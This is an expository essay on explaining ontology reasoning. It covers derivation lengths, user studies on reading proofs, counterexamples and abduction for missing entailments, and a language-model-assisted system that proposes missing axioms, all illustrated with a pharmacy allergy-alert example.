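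For Anna and Ben, the pattern is a prescription that contains amoxicillin and is for a person with a recorded reaction. Both prescriptions contain amoxicillin, so the answer to Anna's question is the recorded reaction. A pharmacist would give a similar short answer.

The definition also permits the useless answer that Alice got an interview and Bob didn't. Koopmann and colleagues exclude it by using only facts that somebody entered, or by preferring explanations in which the two people have as much as possible in common. In EL with ⊥, software can check in polynomial time whether another explanation could use only part of the same difference. Checking whether any other explanation has a difference with fewer facts is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

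The foil may also be another class instead of another individual. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers questions such as why the system classifies Bob as a theorist and not as an AI expert. A pharmacist might ask why p1 is contraindicated and not only marked for caution.

Both approaches require the user to supply the foil, and Anna may not have Ben in mind. She may be wondering why she can't have amoxicillin now when she took it last year without trouble. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should reflect the recipient's reasoning. A pharmacist can learn that reasoning by asking. And if Anna wants to know why an upset stomach should count as an allergy, comparing her with Ben doesn't help, because the comparison assumes axiom 2, as the full proof does.

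## Long derivations: how long they are and whether people follow them

The alert about Anna rests on eight axioms and takes six steps to prove, so the derivation fits on one screen. Someone who accepts that a derivation is the right kind of answer may still doubt that one ten times as long would help. Researchers have measured how long derivations from real ontologies are and how well people follow them, but they know much more about the length.

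### Lengths in real ontologies

Koopmann reports, based on an analysis of a large collection of ontologies, that proofs from the reasoner ELK rarely have more than 20 inference steps. The comparisons of proofs described earlier count statements instead. The number of steps equals the number of statements that aren't axioms, because each of those is the conclusion of exactly one step. The pharmacy's proof has 14 statements, 8 of which are axioms, so it has 6 steps.

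Borgwardt reports that justifications contain 10.7 axioms on average and 25 at most. These figures come from the same 1,573 conclusions that researchers used to compare ELK's proofs with others, and how that set was built affects what the average means. Alrabbaa and colleagues built it in 2020 from the ontologies in the EL track of a 2015 competition for OWL reasoners. They dropped every statement that goes beyond EL and simple hierarchies of relations. They then used ELK to compute all justifications for conclusions of the form "every A is a B" or "A and B are the same class", and merged justifications that differ only in their names. For example, "every amoxicillin is a penicillin, and every penicillin is an antibiotic" has the same pattern as "every cow is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal", so the two count as one.

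The 1,573 patterns stand for 2,308,562 justifications, or nearly 1,500 each on average. But each pattern counts only once towards the average of 10.7 axioms, however often it occurs. Long justifications can differ from one another in more ways than short ones, so they probably share a pattern less often. If so, an engineer who clicks on a random conclusion should expect a justification shorter than 10.7 axioms. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn did not merge justifications into patterns, and those in their sample from SNOMED CT averaged seven axioms.

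The maximum of 25, however, is too low as a limit for ontologies in general, since the longest justification in that SNOMED CT sample had 36 axioms. The 2015 set may also lack some of the worst cases. The computer ran out of memory while computing justifications for four ontologies, so conclusions that occur only in those ontologies are missing. Partly for this reason, Alrabbaa and colleagues warned in 2025 that the set is not fully representative.

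It also covers only lightweight logic. When Alrabbaa and colleagues tried to extract a similar set from ontologies in an extension of ALC, they hit time and memory limits and found few conclusions they didn't already have. So we can learn little from the figures about logics with "or", "not" and "only", where single steps are harder to follow. And since every conclusion in the set is about classes, none is quite like the alert about Anna, which is about a particular prescription.

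Borgwardt also compared the length of each ELK proof with that of its justification. With each pattern counted once, a proof had on average 2.53 times as many statements as its justification had axioms (standard deviation 0.87). With patterns weighted by how often they occurred, the average fell to 1.97 (standard deviation 0.33). A ratio of 2 means one inference step for each axiom. The pharmacy's proof has 14 statements for 8 axioms, a slightly lower ratio of 1.75.

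These two ratios give a proof of 21 to 27 statements, or 10 to 16 steps, for a justification of 10.7 axioms. That agrees with Koopmann's remark about a size of 20 if the 20 refers to steps. If it refers to statements, a proof of average length in this set would already exceed it.

A small number of proofs were three to five times as long as their justifications, and a few outliers were more than ten times as long. Many of the extreme cases involve definitions. One justification consists of five axioms stating that class A is equivalent to C, C to E, E to F, F to D, and D to B. Most people would see at once that A and B are the same class, because all six names stand for one thing. ELK's proof has 24 statements because it splits each equivalence into two inclusions and then works along the chain in both directions.

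Length is therefore an unreliable guide to difficulty, and Borgwardt also measured difficulty directly, with Horridge and colleagues' formula for scoring a set of premises and its conclusion. In the example where grass turns out to be an animal, the justification scores 400 points. The steps of its proof average 236 points, but the hardest scores 380, almost as much as the whole justification.

The rest of the set shows the same pattern. Weighted by frequency, the average step of an ELK proof was about half as hard as the justification (a ratio of 0.52), but the hardest step was almost as hard (0.99). At least by this formula, a proof usually breaks the easy parts of an argument into easier ones and leaves one step about as difficult as the original problem. In the grass example, the difficult step goes from "whatever eats only grass is an animal" to "whatever eats nothing is an animal".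 A reader who doesn't see that a thing that eats nothing also "eats only grass" will get stuck there, even if the other steps are clear.

Borgwardt cautions that nobody yet knows which measures best describe how comprehensible a proof is. The proof's overall structure matters as well as its individual steps. Readers may also reason by different rules from the software's, which could make even an easy step confusing.

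### Large rule systems and single answers

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, because a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. One of his tests is whether a person could work through every calculation from the input in a reasonable time. Nobody could do that with the 379,704 axioms in an old release of SNOMED CT, even though each axiom is readable.

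Lipton also noted that a large model may need little computation to produce one answer. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes, but a single answer depends only on the dozen or so along one path. The difference is even greater for derivations. The conclusion that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand needed six axioms, and the other 379,698 could be deleted without affecting it. Users of a neural network have no such guarantee that they can ignore almost all of it.

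Given the measured lengths, Lipton's objection doesn't hold for single conclusions in lightweight ontologies. A person can read a justification of ten or even twenty-five axioms, though it may take some time. The objection still stands for questions about the system as a whole. If the pharmacy's engineer wants to know which prescriptions would trigger an alert after a change to axiom 2, one derivation is of little use, and there may be thousands to read. A short derivation also doesn't rule out other routes to the same conclusion, and one conclusion in SNOMED CT had 942,658 justifications.

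Whether people can follow a long derivation also depends on the kind of reasoning it uses. The figures for EL are not evidence that a user could comfortably read one of Cyc's hundred-step arguments.

Mathematics has even longer derivations, and computers can verify them without anyone understanding them. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts considers one of the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so the conjecture is false, and anyone can rerun the check without following the argument. But mathematicians still have to study the argument to learn why the paths in some polyhedra must be so long, or whether the same idea would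 settle a related problem. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, because Lean checks only that the proof fits the statement. A pharmacist given a proof of a thousand steps would be in a similar position. A checker could confirm that the alert follows from the axioms, but the pharmacist still couldn't tell which axioms to doubt.

### Which inferences people get wrong

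Most derivations from lightweight ontologies are short enough to read, but people misunderstand short ones too. Horridge and colleagues ran a user study with justifications for more than 100 conclusions from published ontologies and found that a wide range of people could not understand about 20% of the justifications. The figure is only a rough indication, because they describe the study in a few sentences and don't say how many people took part or what counted as understanding. It also depends on which conclusions they chose, since a sample full of simple chains would have produced fewer failures.

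Horridge and colleagues used the results to develop their difficulty formula. According to Borgwardt, several later user studies supported the formula by relating its scores to the number of errors people made.

Nguyen, Power and colleagues (*Measuring the Understandability of Deduction Rules for OWL*, 2012) tested single steps by writing common inference rules in English and measuring how many people handled each one correctly. People did very well on some rules and very badly on others. One rule that caused great difficulty says that a thing with no ratings counts as having only four-star ratings. If a good film is anything that has only four-star ratings, then anything with no ratings at all is a good film. The same kind of inference leads to the conclusions that grass is an animal and that an empty box contains only penicillins.

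Readers can also make the opposite mistake of taking "every A has only rs that are Bs" to imply that every A has an r that is a B. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues point out in *In the Head of the Beholder* (2022) that this does not follow. A pharmacist who reads that a box contains only penicillins will naturally assume that it contains some penicillin, but the statement is also true of an empty box. It would be odd to describe an empty box this way in conversation, so people have little practice with the literal meaning.

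*Predicting the Understandability of OWL Inferences* (2013), a follow-up paper by Nguyen and colleagues, estimates the chance that someone follows a longer inference by multiplying the chances for its steps. If a reader gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance of getting through the pharmacy's six steps is about 53%, and for 16 steps it is about 19%. They tested the model only on two-step inferences, where it worked reasonably well. For longer proofs, multiplication probably underestimates the chance, because ELK has only a few rules, and a reader who has understood one of them is likely to understand it again. However, one hard step can stop a reader even if all the others are easy.

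### Trees, text and interactive proofs

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues ran four studies on how to present a proof. They expected trees to work best for people who are good at logic and text to work best for others.

| Study | Participants | Material | What they compared | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 students who knew some logic | real examples, mainly medical | trees and text, long and short | none |
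| II | 101 people online | nonsense words | a reasoning test and logic tasks | 16.0 out of 24 |
| III | 173 people online | nonsense words | trees and text, static and interactive | 2.4 out of 12 |
| IV | 108 people online | letters | trees and text | 2.3 out of 6 |

In Study I, each student spent about an hour and a half in an online interview, thinking aloud while working through four proofs with surprising conclusions. One was the finger amputation proof from SNOMED CT. Each student saw one proof as a long text, one as a short text, one as a long tree and one as a short tree. The short versions left out easy steps or merged them with others.

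The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones in both formats. At the end they ranked the four versions from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult). The median rank was 1.5 for the short tree, 2 for both the short text and the long tree, and 3.5 for the long text. Only two differences were statistically significant, with the short tree and the short text each ranked easier than the long text. The study found no effect of experience with logic, but with sixteen students it could only have detected a large one.

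These are opinions about difficulty. A logic expert watched the recordings and judged how well each student understood, but the students did not take a test that could show whether short proofs helped them. Leaving out easy steps might make a proof feel easier without changing what people learn from it.

Some students also spotted a counterintuitive axiom immediately, without looking at the proof, so a list of the axioms would have been enough for them. Because this interfered with an experiment on proofs, the researchers avoided real-world topics in the next three studies. But an engineer with medical knowledge does roughly the same when debugging a medical ontology.

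Study II tested whether a standard set of 16 reasoning questions could replace people's own estimates of how good they are at logic. The participants also decided which statements follow from given axioms and filled in a blank in a proof tree. Scores on the reasoning test accounted for 30% of the variation in scores on these tasks, so the researchers used the test to divide participants into groups in the next study.

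Study III was the main comparison. Each participant saw four proofs: an interactive tree, a non-interactive tree, an interactive text and a non-interactive text. The interactive tree started with only the conclusion and let people open the premises below it. The interactive text started with the first assumption and revealed one sentence at a time. A typical sentence was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." For each proof, participants answered three questions, such as which statement could correctly replace a given deduction, or which parts of a summary were wrong.

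The average score was 2.36 out of 12. Participants in the upper half on the reasoning test averaged 2.87 and those in the lower half 1.90. Neither the scores nor the ratings people gave after each proof differed significantly between the four versions. In the final ranking, people put the interactive tree ahead of both kinds of text and the static tree ahead of the static text. These preferences were weak and came mainly from the upper half.

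A score this low makes the comparison of formats hard to interpret. When most people get nearly everything wrong, a small benefit from one format hardly shows in the scores, which statisticians call a floor effect. About 61% of the participants had never worked with propositional logic, the simplest kind. They had to learn what a proof tree is, remember a made-up vocabulary and answer questions with six options, more than one of which could be right. Fifteen commented on how hard the task was.

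To correct this, Study IV used simpler proofs, with letters instead of nonsense words. Each participant saw either only trees or only text. The average score rose from 20% of the available points in Study III to 38%. But scores on the reasoning test no longer predicted scores on the proofs, so the researchers dropped the planned comparison between stronger and weaker reasoners. The proof scores, out of only six points, may have been too coarse. The participants also did worse on the reasoning test than those in the earlier studies. Alrabbaa and colleagues report no performance advantage for either trees or text, whether or not they took reasoning ability into account.

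Using paid online participants allowed larger samples but lowered the quality of the answers. Everyone received the same amount, so people who finished quickly earned more per hour. Several people finished one of the larger studies in under 15 minutes and still passed the attention checks. Study III took 51 minutes on average.

Nonsense words have a different drawback. They ensure that people rely on logic alone, which is what the researchers wanted to test, but they also keep experts from using their knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist who reads "d1 is a penicillin" already knows this, whereas someone who reads that a woal is a kake has to remember it. The low scores in Study III therefore probably underestimate how well a pharmacist would follow the proof about Anna. They don't show whether the pharmacist would notice that axiom 2 is doubtful, because participants knew nothing about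 luxis that could make them doubt a statement.

All of these comparisons are between one proof and another. None of the four studies compared participants who saw a proof with participants who saw only the justification, which would test whether the steps in between help at all. Alrabbaa and colleagues leave this comparison to future work and expect it to show a larger effect than the choice of format.

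### Readers who already know part of the proof

Proofs could also be shorter for people who know the subject. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues tested this idea in *In the Heart of the Beholder* (2026), which continues the series with Studies V to VIII. Studies V and VI deal with conclusions that do not follow, and Studies VII and VIII deal with prior knowledge.

In Study VII, 95 people each read two proofs in Evonne, the web application that draws proofs as diagrams. One proof was about magical artefacts and the other about science fiction, so nobody could know the subject beforehand. Before one of the proofs, each participant watched a short video with background knowledge relevant to about half of that proof's steps. The video made them an "expert" on that proof and left them a "novice" on the other, and the researchers varied which came first.

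Each proof started out completely folded. Participants knew that the software counted their clicks and that they should open a step only if they needed it. They then filled five blanks in a text about the proof, choosing from three options for each, with the proof still available to them. The researchers expected experts to click less, finish faster and find the task easier.

Borgwardt and colleagues found no measurable difference in clicks, time or perceived difficulty. Experts did not fill in the blanks more accurately either. The result stayed the same when they looked only at the 80 participants who had made no mistakes. They had designed the study to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit.

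Practice, on the other hand, visibly affected the times. Of the 102 people in Studies VII and VIII together, 77 were faster on their second proof than on their first, but only 46 were faster as experts than as novices. Learning how the task worked apparently saved more time than knowing about magical artefacts.

Study VIII repeated the procedure with seven people who knew some logic and then interviewed them. They tended to rate the task "slightly easy" as experts and "slightly difficult" as novices. The researchers had looked for this effect in Study VII, but results from seven people are only weak evidence for it.

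The interviews were more useful for finding out what had gone wrong. Participants could fill in three of the five blanks correctly, which was enough to pass, from the wording of the text alone. Random guessing would also produce three or more correct answers about one time in five. The instructions also conflicted, because participants had to understand the proof well enough to complete a text about it, but leave it folded unless they needed to open it. Some prioritized one instruction, some the other, and some looked for a compromise. Borgwardt and colleagues conclude that counting clicks did not work as a measure.

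Some participants who had watched the video still opened the whole proof, because they weren't sure they could trust what they had learned. This is unsurprising, since they had only a few minutes of instruction about an invented world. A pharmacist with years of experience with penicillins would have less reason to check that amoxicillin is one. Study VII therefore shows that a short video did not change how people read a proof, but leaves open whether real expertise would.

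Borgwardt and colleagues now recommend supervised studies, preferably with people who know the formal language, and more tasks for each condition. Such studies produce better data but have fewer participants, because logicians are hard to recruit and every session takes up a researcher's time. The participants are also less like users such as the pharmacist. None of the eight studies involved specialists working with an ontology from their own field, the situation in the pharmacy example.

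### Shortening, folding and tailoring

To make a proof easier to take in, software can shorten it, collapse parts of it, or tailor it to what the reader knows. People like at least some of these changes, but no study in this series has yet shown that any of them improves understanding.

Shortening derivations has the best support, which comes from the ratings in Study I. Some steps can clearly be cut. For example, a reasoner may derive "nothing is both a B and a C" from "nothing is both a C and a B" because it needs the terms in a particular order, and few readers will miss that step. Evidence from other readers is less clear. According to Alrabbaa and colleagues, Schiller and colleagues tested short and long English explanations on computer scientists in 2017 and found that opinions on conciseness were mixed and not very strong.

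Shortening a proof can also go too far. If software merges enough steps, only a single step from the axioms to the conclusion remains, which is just the justification again. The 2020 comparison by Alrabbaa and colleagues suggests that steps can become more difficult well before that point. Most of the elimination proofs built with the tool LETHE were about as short as ELK's or shorter. But when the hardest steps in the two proofs differed in difficulty score, LETHE's was more often the harder one.

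A proof generator could instead aim for easy steps. Alrabbaa and colleagues found that ELK's steps were easier on average than those of the 2005 rules for 1,281 of the 1,573 conclusions, and easier than the textbook rules' steps for 1,062. A formula assigned the difficulty scores, so it is unknown whether readers would notice the difference. A low average also doesn't help much if the one step about "only" is still as hard. A sentence explaining that a thing with no ratings counts as having only good ratings might help with that step more than any rearrangement of the proof.

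Folding keeps the whole proof and lets the reader decide how much of it to open. The interactive tree in Study III worked this way, and people ranked it well, but their scores were no better than with a static page. Because of the floor effect, this is weak evidence against folding. Folding might also help more with longer proofs, since it adds little when the proof already fits on the screen.

With tailoring, the software chooses what to show. Alrabbaa and colleagues designed Evonne so that it can omit the explanation of statements that use only terms the reader knows. Study VII was about the reasoning behind this feature but did not test it, since all participants got the same folded proof and decided for themselves what to open. A direct test would give one group a proof without the steps they supposedly know and another group the full proof, then compare how well the two groups understand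 it.

In Study VIII, people opened steps they had already learned about because they doubted them and wanted to check them. They could not have done so if the software had removed those steps. This suggests that such a feature should fold familiar steps rather than omit them. A folded step takes up almost as little space as an omitted one, and the pharmacist can still open it.

For now, people who have already learned to read proofs are the most likely to benefit. Borgwardt notes that logic-based reasoning is explainable in theory, but understanding the explanations often takes expert training and a lot of time. The pharmacy's engineer can spend an afternoon on a 16-step proof if it leads to the faulty axiom, but a pharmacist with a queue at the counter has perhaps a minute. No one has yet measured how much of even a six-step proof a pharmacist can understand in that time.

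## When knowledge is missing: explaining why something does not follow

A pharmacist may also want to know why the system has not raised an alert. Ben's prescription is for amoxicillin too, and the pharmacy records it as four facts: Prescription(p2), contains(p2,d2), Amoxicillin(d2) and prescribedTo(p2,ben). The pharmacist vaguely remembers Ben mentioning a rash after some antibiotic and expected an alert, but none appears.

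Contraindicated(p2) is a missing entailment, a statement that a user expected to follow but that doesn't. The records contain nothing about Ben's allergies, so under the open-world assumption he may or may not have an allergy. The system can't derive that p2 is safe either. Even a record that Ben tolerates penicillin would not change that, because Axiom 3 gives one way for a prescription to be contraindicated and no axiom rules out others, such as a clash with another drug he takes.

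So there is no derivation to show, and nothing quite like a justification can replace it. Anna's alert follows from eight axioms whatever else the knowledge base contains, so a reader can ignore the rest. Ben's alert is missing because no combination of axioms in the whole knowledge base produces it. The explanation for its absence is also less durable, since a single new entry about Ben could trigger the alert, while new axioms never cancel Anna's.

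*Connection-minimal Abduction in EL via Translation to FOL* (Haifani, Koopmann and colleagues, 2022) noted that researchers had paid less attention to explaining why a statement does not follow than to explaining conclusions, and that standard tools did not support such explanations. The Evee plug-ins have since added counterexamples, which show how the expected statement could be false, and abduction, which looks for what would make it follow.

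### A situation in which Ben is not allergic

A counterexample is a model of the knowledge base in which the expected statement is false. Here is one for Ben:

| Class or relation | Members |
|---|---|
| Prescription | p1, p2 |
| Amoxicillin, Penicillin | d1, d2 |
| contains | p1 contains d1, p2 contains d2 |
| prescribedTo | p1 is for Anna, p2 is for Ben |
| HasRecordedReaction, PenicillinAllergic | Anna |
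| Contraindicated | p1 |
| Ibuprofen, AntiInflammatory | none |

All nine original axioms and the four new facts hold in this situation, and p2 is not contraindicated. If we add Ben to PenicillinAllergic and p2 to Contraindicated, the axioms still hold. Because p2 is contraindicated in one model and not in the other, the knowledge base does not determine whether it is contraindicated.

The table contains only what the axioms require. Every EL knowledge base has a "canonical" model of this kind, in which an EL statement is true only if it follows from the axioms, so the same model is a counterexample to every EL statement that does not follow. But because Ben has no allergy in the model, a hurried reader may conclude that he has none, as if it were a closed-world database, when the model shows only that he might have none.

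For Ben, the relevant part is p2, d2 and Ben himself, and the pharmacist can ignore Anna. Larger models need more pruning. Borgwardt gives the example of a medical ontology that does not entail that neuromyelitis optica, an inflammatory disease of the nervous system, is a form of multiple sclerosis. The model that shows this has eleven elements, including the optic nerve, a cerebral lesion and the cerebrospinal fluid. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2023), in *Why Not?*, describe four ways of cutting down such a model:

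- Keep one case of neuromyelitis optica and whatever the ontology requires it to have.
- Add a case of multiple sclerosis for comparison.
- Keep only the conditions that multiple sclerosis has to meet and this case of neuromyelitis optica does not, such as a raised lymphocyte count in the spinal fluid.
- Simplify those conditions. If one of them requires a chain of three relations and the first link is already missing, show only the missing link.

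The comparisons work only if the ontology contains conditions that every member of the second class must meet. The pharmacy's ontology has none for contraindicated prescriptions, because axiom 3 gives a sufficient condition for an alert, not a necessary one. The comparison case would therefore be a thing that is contraindicated and has no other properties.

Evee's two counterexample generators also ignore facts about individuals, so neither can answer the question about Ben. An engineer could instead ask why the system doesn't conclude that every amoxicillin prescription that is for somebody is contraindicated. One generator tries to keep its models small by reusing individuals wherever the axioms allow it. It could return a single individual that is a prescription, a drug and a patient, contains itself and is prescribed to itself, because nothing in the pharmacy's axioms forbids this.

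A pharmacist would learn little from such a model, but an engineer would see that the ontology lacks an axiom saying that drugs are not people. Alrabbaa and colleagues give a similar example with an incomplete pizza ontology. When they ask why a "spicy American" is not a spicy pizza, the counterexample includes a topping that is both mozzarella and tomato, because no axiom separates cheese toppings from vegetable toppings. The user can add the missing axiom beside the diagram and have the software recompute the model.

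### What would have to be true for an alert

A counterexample doesn't necessarily show what to add to the knowledge base, whereas abduction searches for the addition directly. Koopmann defines the task for a knowledge base K and a statement Φ, called the observation, that K does not entail. A hypothesis is a set H of axioms that meets two conditions:

- K ∪ H ⊨ Φ, so the observation follows once we add H.
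- K ∪ H has a model, so H does not contradict what is already there. Otherwise any contradiction would do, since everything follows from it.

The word "observation" comes from the original use of abduction, which is to explain something that people have seen. If the street is wet, it may have rained, or somebody may have spilled water. Nobody has observed that Ben's prescription is contraindicated, but the computation is the same. These are six of the hypotheses for Contraindicated(p2):

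| | Hypothesis | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | Contraindicated(p2) | p2 is contraindicated. |
| B | PenicillinAllergic(ben) | Ben is allergic to penicillin. |
| C | HasRecordedReaction(ben) | Ben has a recorded reaction. |
| D | prescribedTo(p2,anna) | p2 is also for Anna. |
| E | Prescription ⊑ Contraindicated | Every prescription is contraindicated. |
| F | Ibuprofen(ben), AntiInflammatory ⊑ PenicillinAllergic | Ben is an ibuprofen, and every anti-inflammatory is allergic to penicillin. |

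All six meet the definition, so software needs further criteria. It can exclude A by rejecting any hypothesis that entails the observation without the knowledge base. It can exclude E and F by accepting only facts about individuals, a restriction called ABox abduction. The user can exclude D by choosing a vocabulary without the relation prescribedTo.

Requiring minimality rules out none of the six, because none contains a superfluous axiom. Counting axioms does not separate A to E, which have one each. C is stronger than B, because it implies B by axiom 2. B is preferable by one criterion because it assumes less, and C by another because it is more specific. Koopmann notes that users may want either, depending on the purpose. The pharmacist can use B to decide what to ask Ben, while the engineer can use C to see which entry would trigger the alert.

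Hypothesis F detours through axiom 9, which has nothing to do with allergies. Haifani and colleagues proposed "connection-minimality" to exclude such detours when the missing entailment is a general statement in EL. Suppose an ontology states that lions are felines, mammals are animals and houses are buildings, but does not entail that lions are animals. One hypothesis is that felines are mammals. Another, which detours through houses and buildings, is that felines are houses and buildings are mammals.

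To explain why C₁ ⊑ C₂ does not follow, the method looks for a class D₁ that already contains C₁ and a class D₂ that C₂ already contains. D₁ and D₂ must have the same structure, and the hypothesis may only link their matching parts. In the lion example, D₁ is "feline" and D₂ is "mammal", so the hypothesis does not involve houses.

In a longer example, Haifani and colleagues ask why professors are not researchers. Their ontology entails that

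- Professor ⊑ ∃employment.Chair ⊓ ∃qualification.PhD
- ∃employment.ResearchPosition ⊓ ∃qualification.Diploma ⊑ Researcher

Matching the parts gives the hypothesis that a chair is a research position and a PhD is a diploma. In the same ontology, funds providers write grant applications, and anyone who writes a research paper is a researcher. It would therefore also follow that professors are researchers if professors were funds providers and grant applications were research papers. Both hypotheses have two axioms and neither implies the other, so the older criteria don't favor either one, but only the first is connection-minimal. The first could still be false, since some universities have chairs for teaching only.

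### The infected computer and the corona patient

Koopmann gives a pair of examples that shows how far such criteria can go. In the first, the knowledge base has one axiom:

Vulnerable ⊓ ∃inContactWith.Worm ⊑ InfectedComputer

Why is computer c infected? Abduction gives the hypothesis that c is vulnerable and has been in contact with a worm. This is a reasonable explanation. In the second example, the axiom is:

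Patient ⊓ ∃hasVirus.Corona ⊑ CoronaPatient

Why is p a corona patient? The hypothesis is that p is a patient and has the coronavirus, which explains nothing.

The two cases differ only in their names. Replacing "vulnerable" with "patient", "in contact with" with "has virus" and so on turns the first into the second. Any criterion that depends only on logical form must therefore accept both hypotheses or reject both. A person can tell them apart by knowing that contact with a worm causes an infection, whereas being a corona patient means having the coronavirus.

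Software can offer several hypotheses and let the user choose, or ask beforehand which terms an answer may use. For a diagnosis, Koopmann suggests allowing terms for causes but not symptoms. How useful a hypothesis is also depends on who is asking. "There would be an alert if Ben were allergic" helps a trainee who doesn't know what the alert is for, but the pharmacist already knows it.

In Evee, the user enters the missing entailment, moves terms between a permitted and a forbidden list, and receives hypotheses a few at a time. There may be infinitely many hypotheses. In one example, Evee looks for reasons why a patient has Ebola. The patient may have caught it from someone who had contact with an infected bat, from someone whom that person infected, and so on through a chain of any length. Evee shows the shortest chains first.

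Once the user picks a hypothesis, Evee can display a proof that the missing statement follows from it and the knowledge base. For hypothesis B, this proof has the same structure as the proof of Anna's alert from her hospital record. It has the advantages of any derivation, but one of its premises is a supposition that someone must choose first.

### How long a hypothesis can be

A justification can never be longer than the knowledge base, because it is a part of it. Hypotheses have no such limit.

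In EL, hypotheses remain manageable if they consist of facts. Software can list every fact that the chosen vocabulary allows about the individuals already named. EL can't express a contradiction, so adding all these facts can't cause one. If the observation still doesn't follow, no hypothesis in that vocabulary exists. If it does follow, the remove-and-retest method for finding justifications can trim the list.

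This changes with the addition of ⊥, the empty class. Koopmann (2021), in *Signature-Based Abduction with Fresh Individuals and Complex Concepts for Description Logics*, proves that some hypotheses must then be exponentially long. The proof uses axioms that work as a counter by giving things binary numbers with n digits:

1. Anything in class B has the number 0.
2. Anything with an r-link to a thing with the number k has the number k + 1.
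3. Anything with the highest number, 2ⁿ − 1, is in class A.
4. No digit is both 0 and 1. This is where ⊥ comes in.

Suppose we ask why an individual a is not in A and allow only B and r in the answer. The shortest hypothesis is a chain of 2ⁿ − 1 links from a to something in B. For n = 10, the knowledge base has 122 axioms and the hypothesis has 1,024 facts. For n = 20, the knowledge base has 442 axioms and the hypothesis has more than a million facts. Without the fourth rule, two facts would be enough: a is in B, and a has an r-link to itself. Repeated counting along that link would then make every digit of a both 0 and 1.

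In ALC, a hypothesis may also need compound classes with "only" and "or", and the smallest hypothesis can be triple-exponentially long. An example of this growth rate is 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), which has 78 digits when n = 3. If axioms can also state that a relation has at most one value, as when each person has only one father, there is no general limit on length, and no program can always determine whether a hypothesis exists.

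Koopmann designed these knowledge bases as worst cases. An existing system computes hypotheses for realistic ontologies in many cases, even with compound classes. But limiting a hypothesis's length doesn't remove the difficulty, because even in EL, deciding whether a hypothesis of at most a given length exists is NP-complete.

### Which explanation people prefer

Borgwardt and colleagues compared counterexamples with abduction in Studies V and VI of their series. Study V had 63 participants from a computer science course at TU Dresden. Eighteen received no explanations, 24 received counterexamples and 21 received hypotheses from abduction.

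Each participant worked on three common kinds of missing entailment, using small ontologies about pizzas and films. In one, an ontology lists the ingredients of a pizza Margherita and states that vegetarian products have only vegetarian ingredients. It doesn't follow that a Margherita is vegetarian, because no axiom rules out other ingredients. After studying an example like this, with or without an explanation, participants decided whether similar statements followed.

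The average score out of 24 was 21.2 without explanations, 21.5 with counterexamples and 20.8 with abduction. The differences were not statistically significant. But most people got nearly everything right without help, so the explanations had little room to improve the scores. The sample was also much smaller than the 158 people the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. Participants rated counterexamples only slightly more helpful.

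In Study VI, the researchers interviewed 18 regular users of the ontology editor Protégé while they repaired ontologies. The users had to add or change axioms so that a statement such as "every American Hot is a spicy pizza" would follow. They did this once without support, once with a counterexample and once with abduction. Sixteen preferred abduction to no support, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no support. Between the two, ten preferred abduction and six preferred counterexamples.

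These are preferences, and the study did not test whether the repairs were better or faster. The task also suited abduction, because participants knew that the statement was supposed to hold and abduction listed axioms that would make it hold. The pharmacist, however, doesn't know whether there should be an alert for Ben, so a counterexample, which doesn't suggest that anything needs repair, may be more useful.

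### When a language model supplies the missing axiom

Software that judges hypotheses by their form can't tell that felines are mammals rather than houses, but a language model usually can. Yang and colleagues built NeurOWL, which uses a language model to propose missing axioms. The user doesn't have to specify a vocabulary, and the system doesn't assume that the expected statement is true. It answers "true" or "false" and explains each "true" answer.

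Suppose an ontology states that cats are mammals and mammals are animals, but leaves out that pet cats are cats. The question is whether pet cats are animals. NeurOWL proceeds as follows:

1. A reasoner checks whether the statement already follows. Here it doesn't.
2. The system looks for a class in between. It takes the classes directly below "animal" and asks the language model whether pet cats belong to any of them. It can also take the classes directly above "pet cat" and ask whether they fall under "animal".
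3. If this fails, a second model ranks the other classes by similarity in meaning, and the language model judges the best candidates. As a last resort, the language model judges the original statement directly.

If the language model accepts that pet cats are cats, the explanation consists of that guess and a justification from the ontology for the statement that cats are animals.

Yang and colleagues tested the system by removing information from three real ontologies. They then asked it about statements that no longer followed, mixed with an equal number of randomly chosen statements that had never followed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted statements that were correct with the share of correct statements that the system accepted, with 1 being a perfect score. The last two columns count a correct "true" only if the explanation is also right.

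| Ontology and type of missing link | Right verdict | And at least one right link | And no wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodOn (food), named classes | 0.960 | 0.894 | 0.793 |
| SNOMED CT, named classes | 0.968 | 0.849 | 0.662 |
| Gene Ontology, named classes | 0.834 | 0.699 | 0.539 |
| SNOMED CT, relations | 0.867 | 0.528 | 0.184 |
| Gene Ontology, relations | 0.756 | 0.272 | 0.156 |

The explanations are less reliable than the verdicts. The gap is widest for links that involve a relation, such as "is located in some part of the hand", where NeurOWL often reaches the right verdict but gets at least one link wrong. False statements that are close to true ones also make the task harder, reducing the three scores for named classes in SNOMED CT to 0.862, 0.747 and 0.571.

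A guessed axiom changes what the explanation guarantees. In one error that Yang and colleagues report, the language model classified one fish of the mackerel family as another. Everything derived from that guess follows correctly, so a proof checker would accept the steps. Koopmann argues that someone can trace a false conclusion to a faulty statement in the knowledge base, but that no longer holds here because nobody had put this statement there. If an engineer then adds the guess to the ontology without checking it, it will appear in later derivations as an ordinary axiom.

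Still, this is better than having only a language model's written reasoning, where nothing separates the guesses from the rest. NeurOWL usually adds no more than two guessed axioms at a time, so an expert knows exactly what to check. The system can also break a guess into smaller ones. In one case, it linked a rare carcinoma to "disorder of nasopharynx" through four intermediate classes over four rounds, and every link was correct. This only helps if the interface clearly marks the guesses.

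### A gap in the records or a gap in the world

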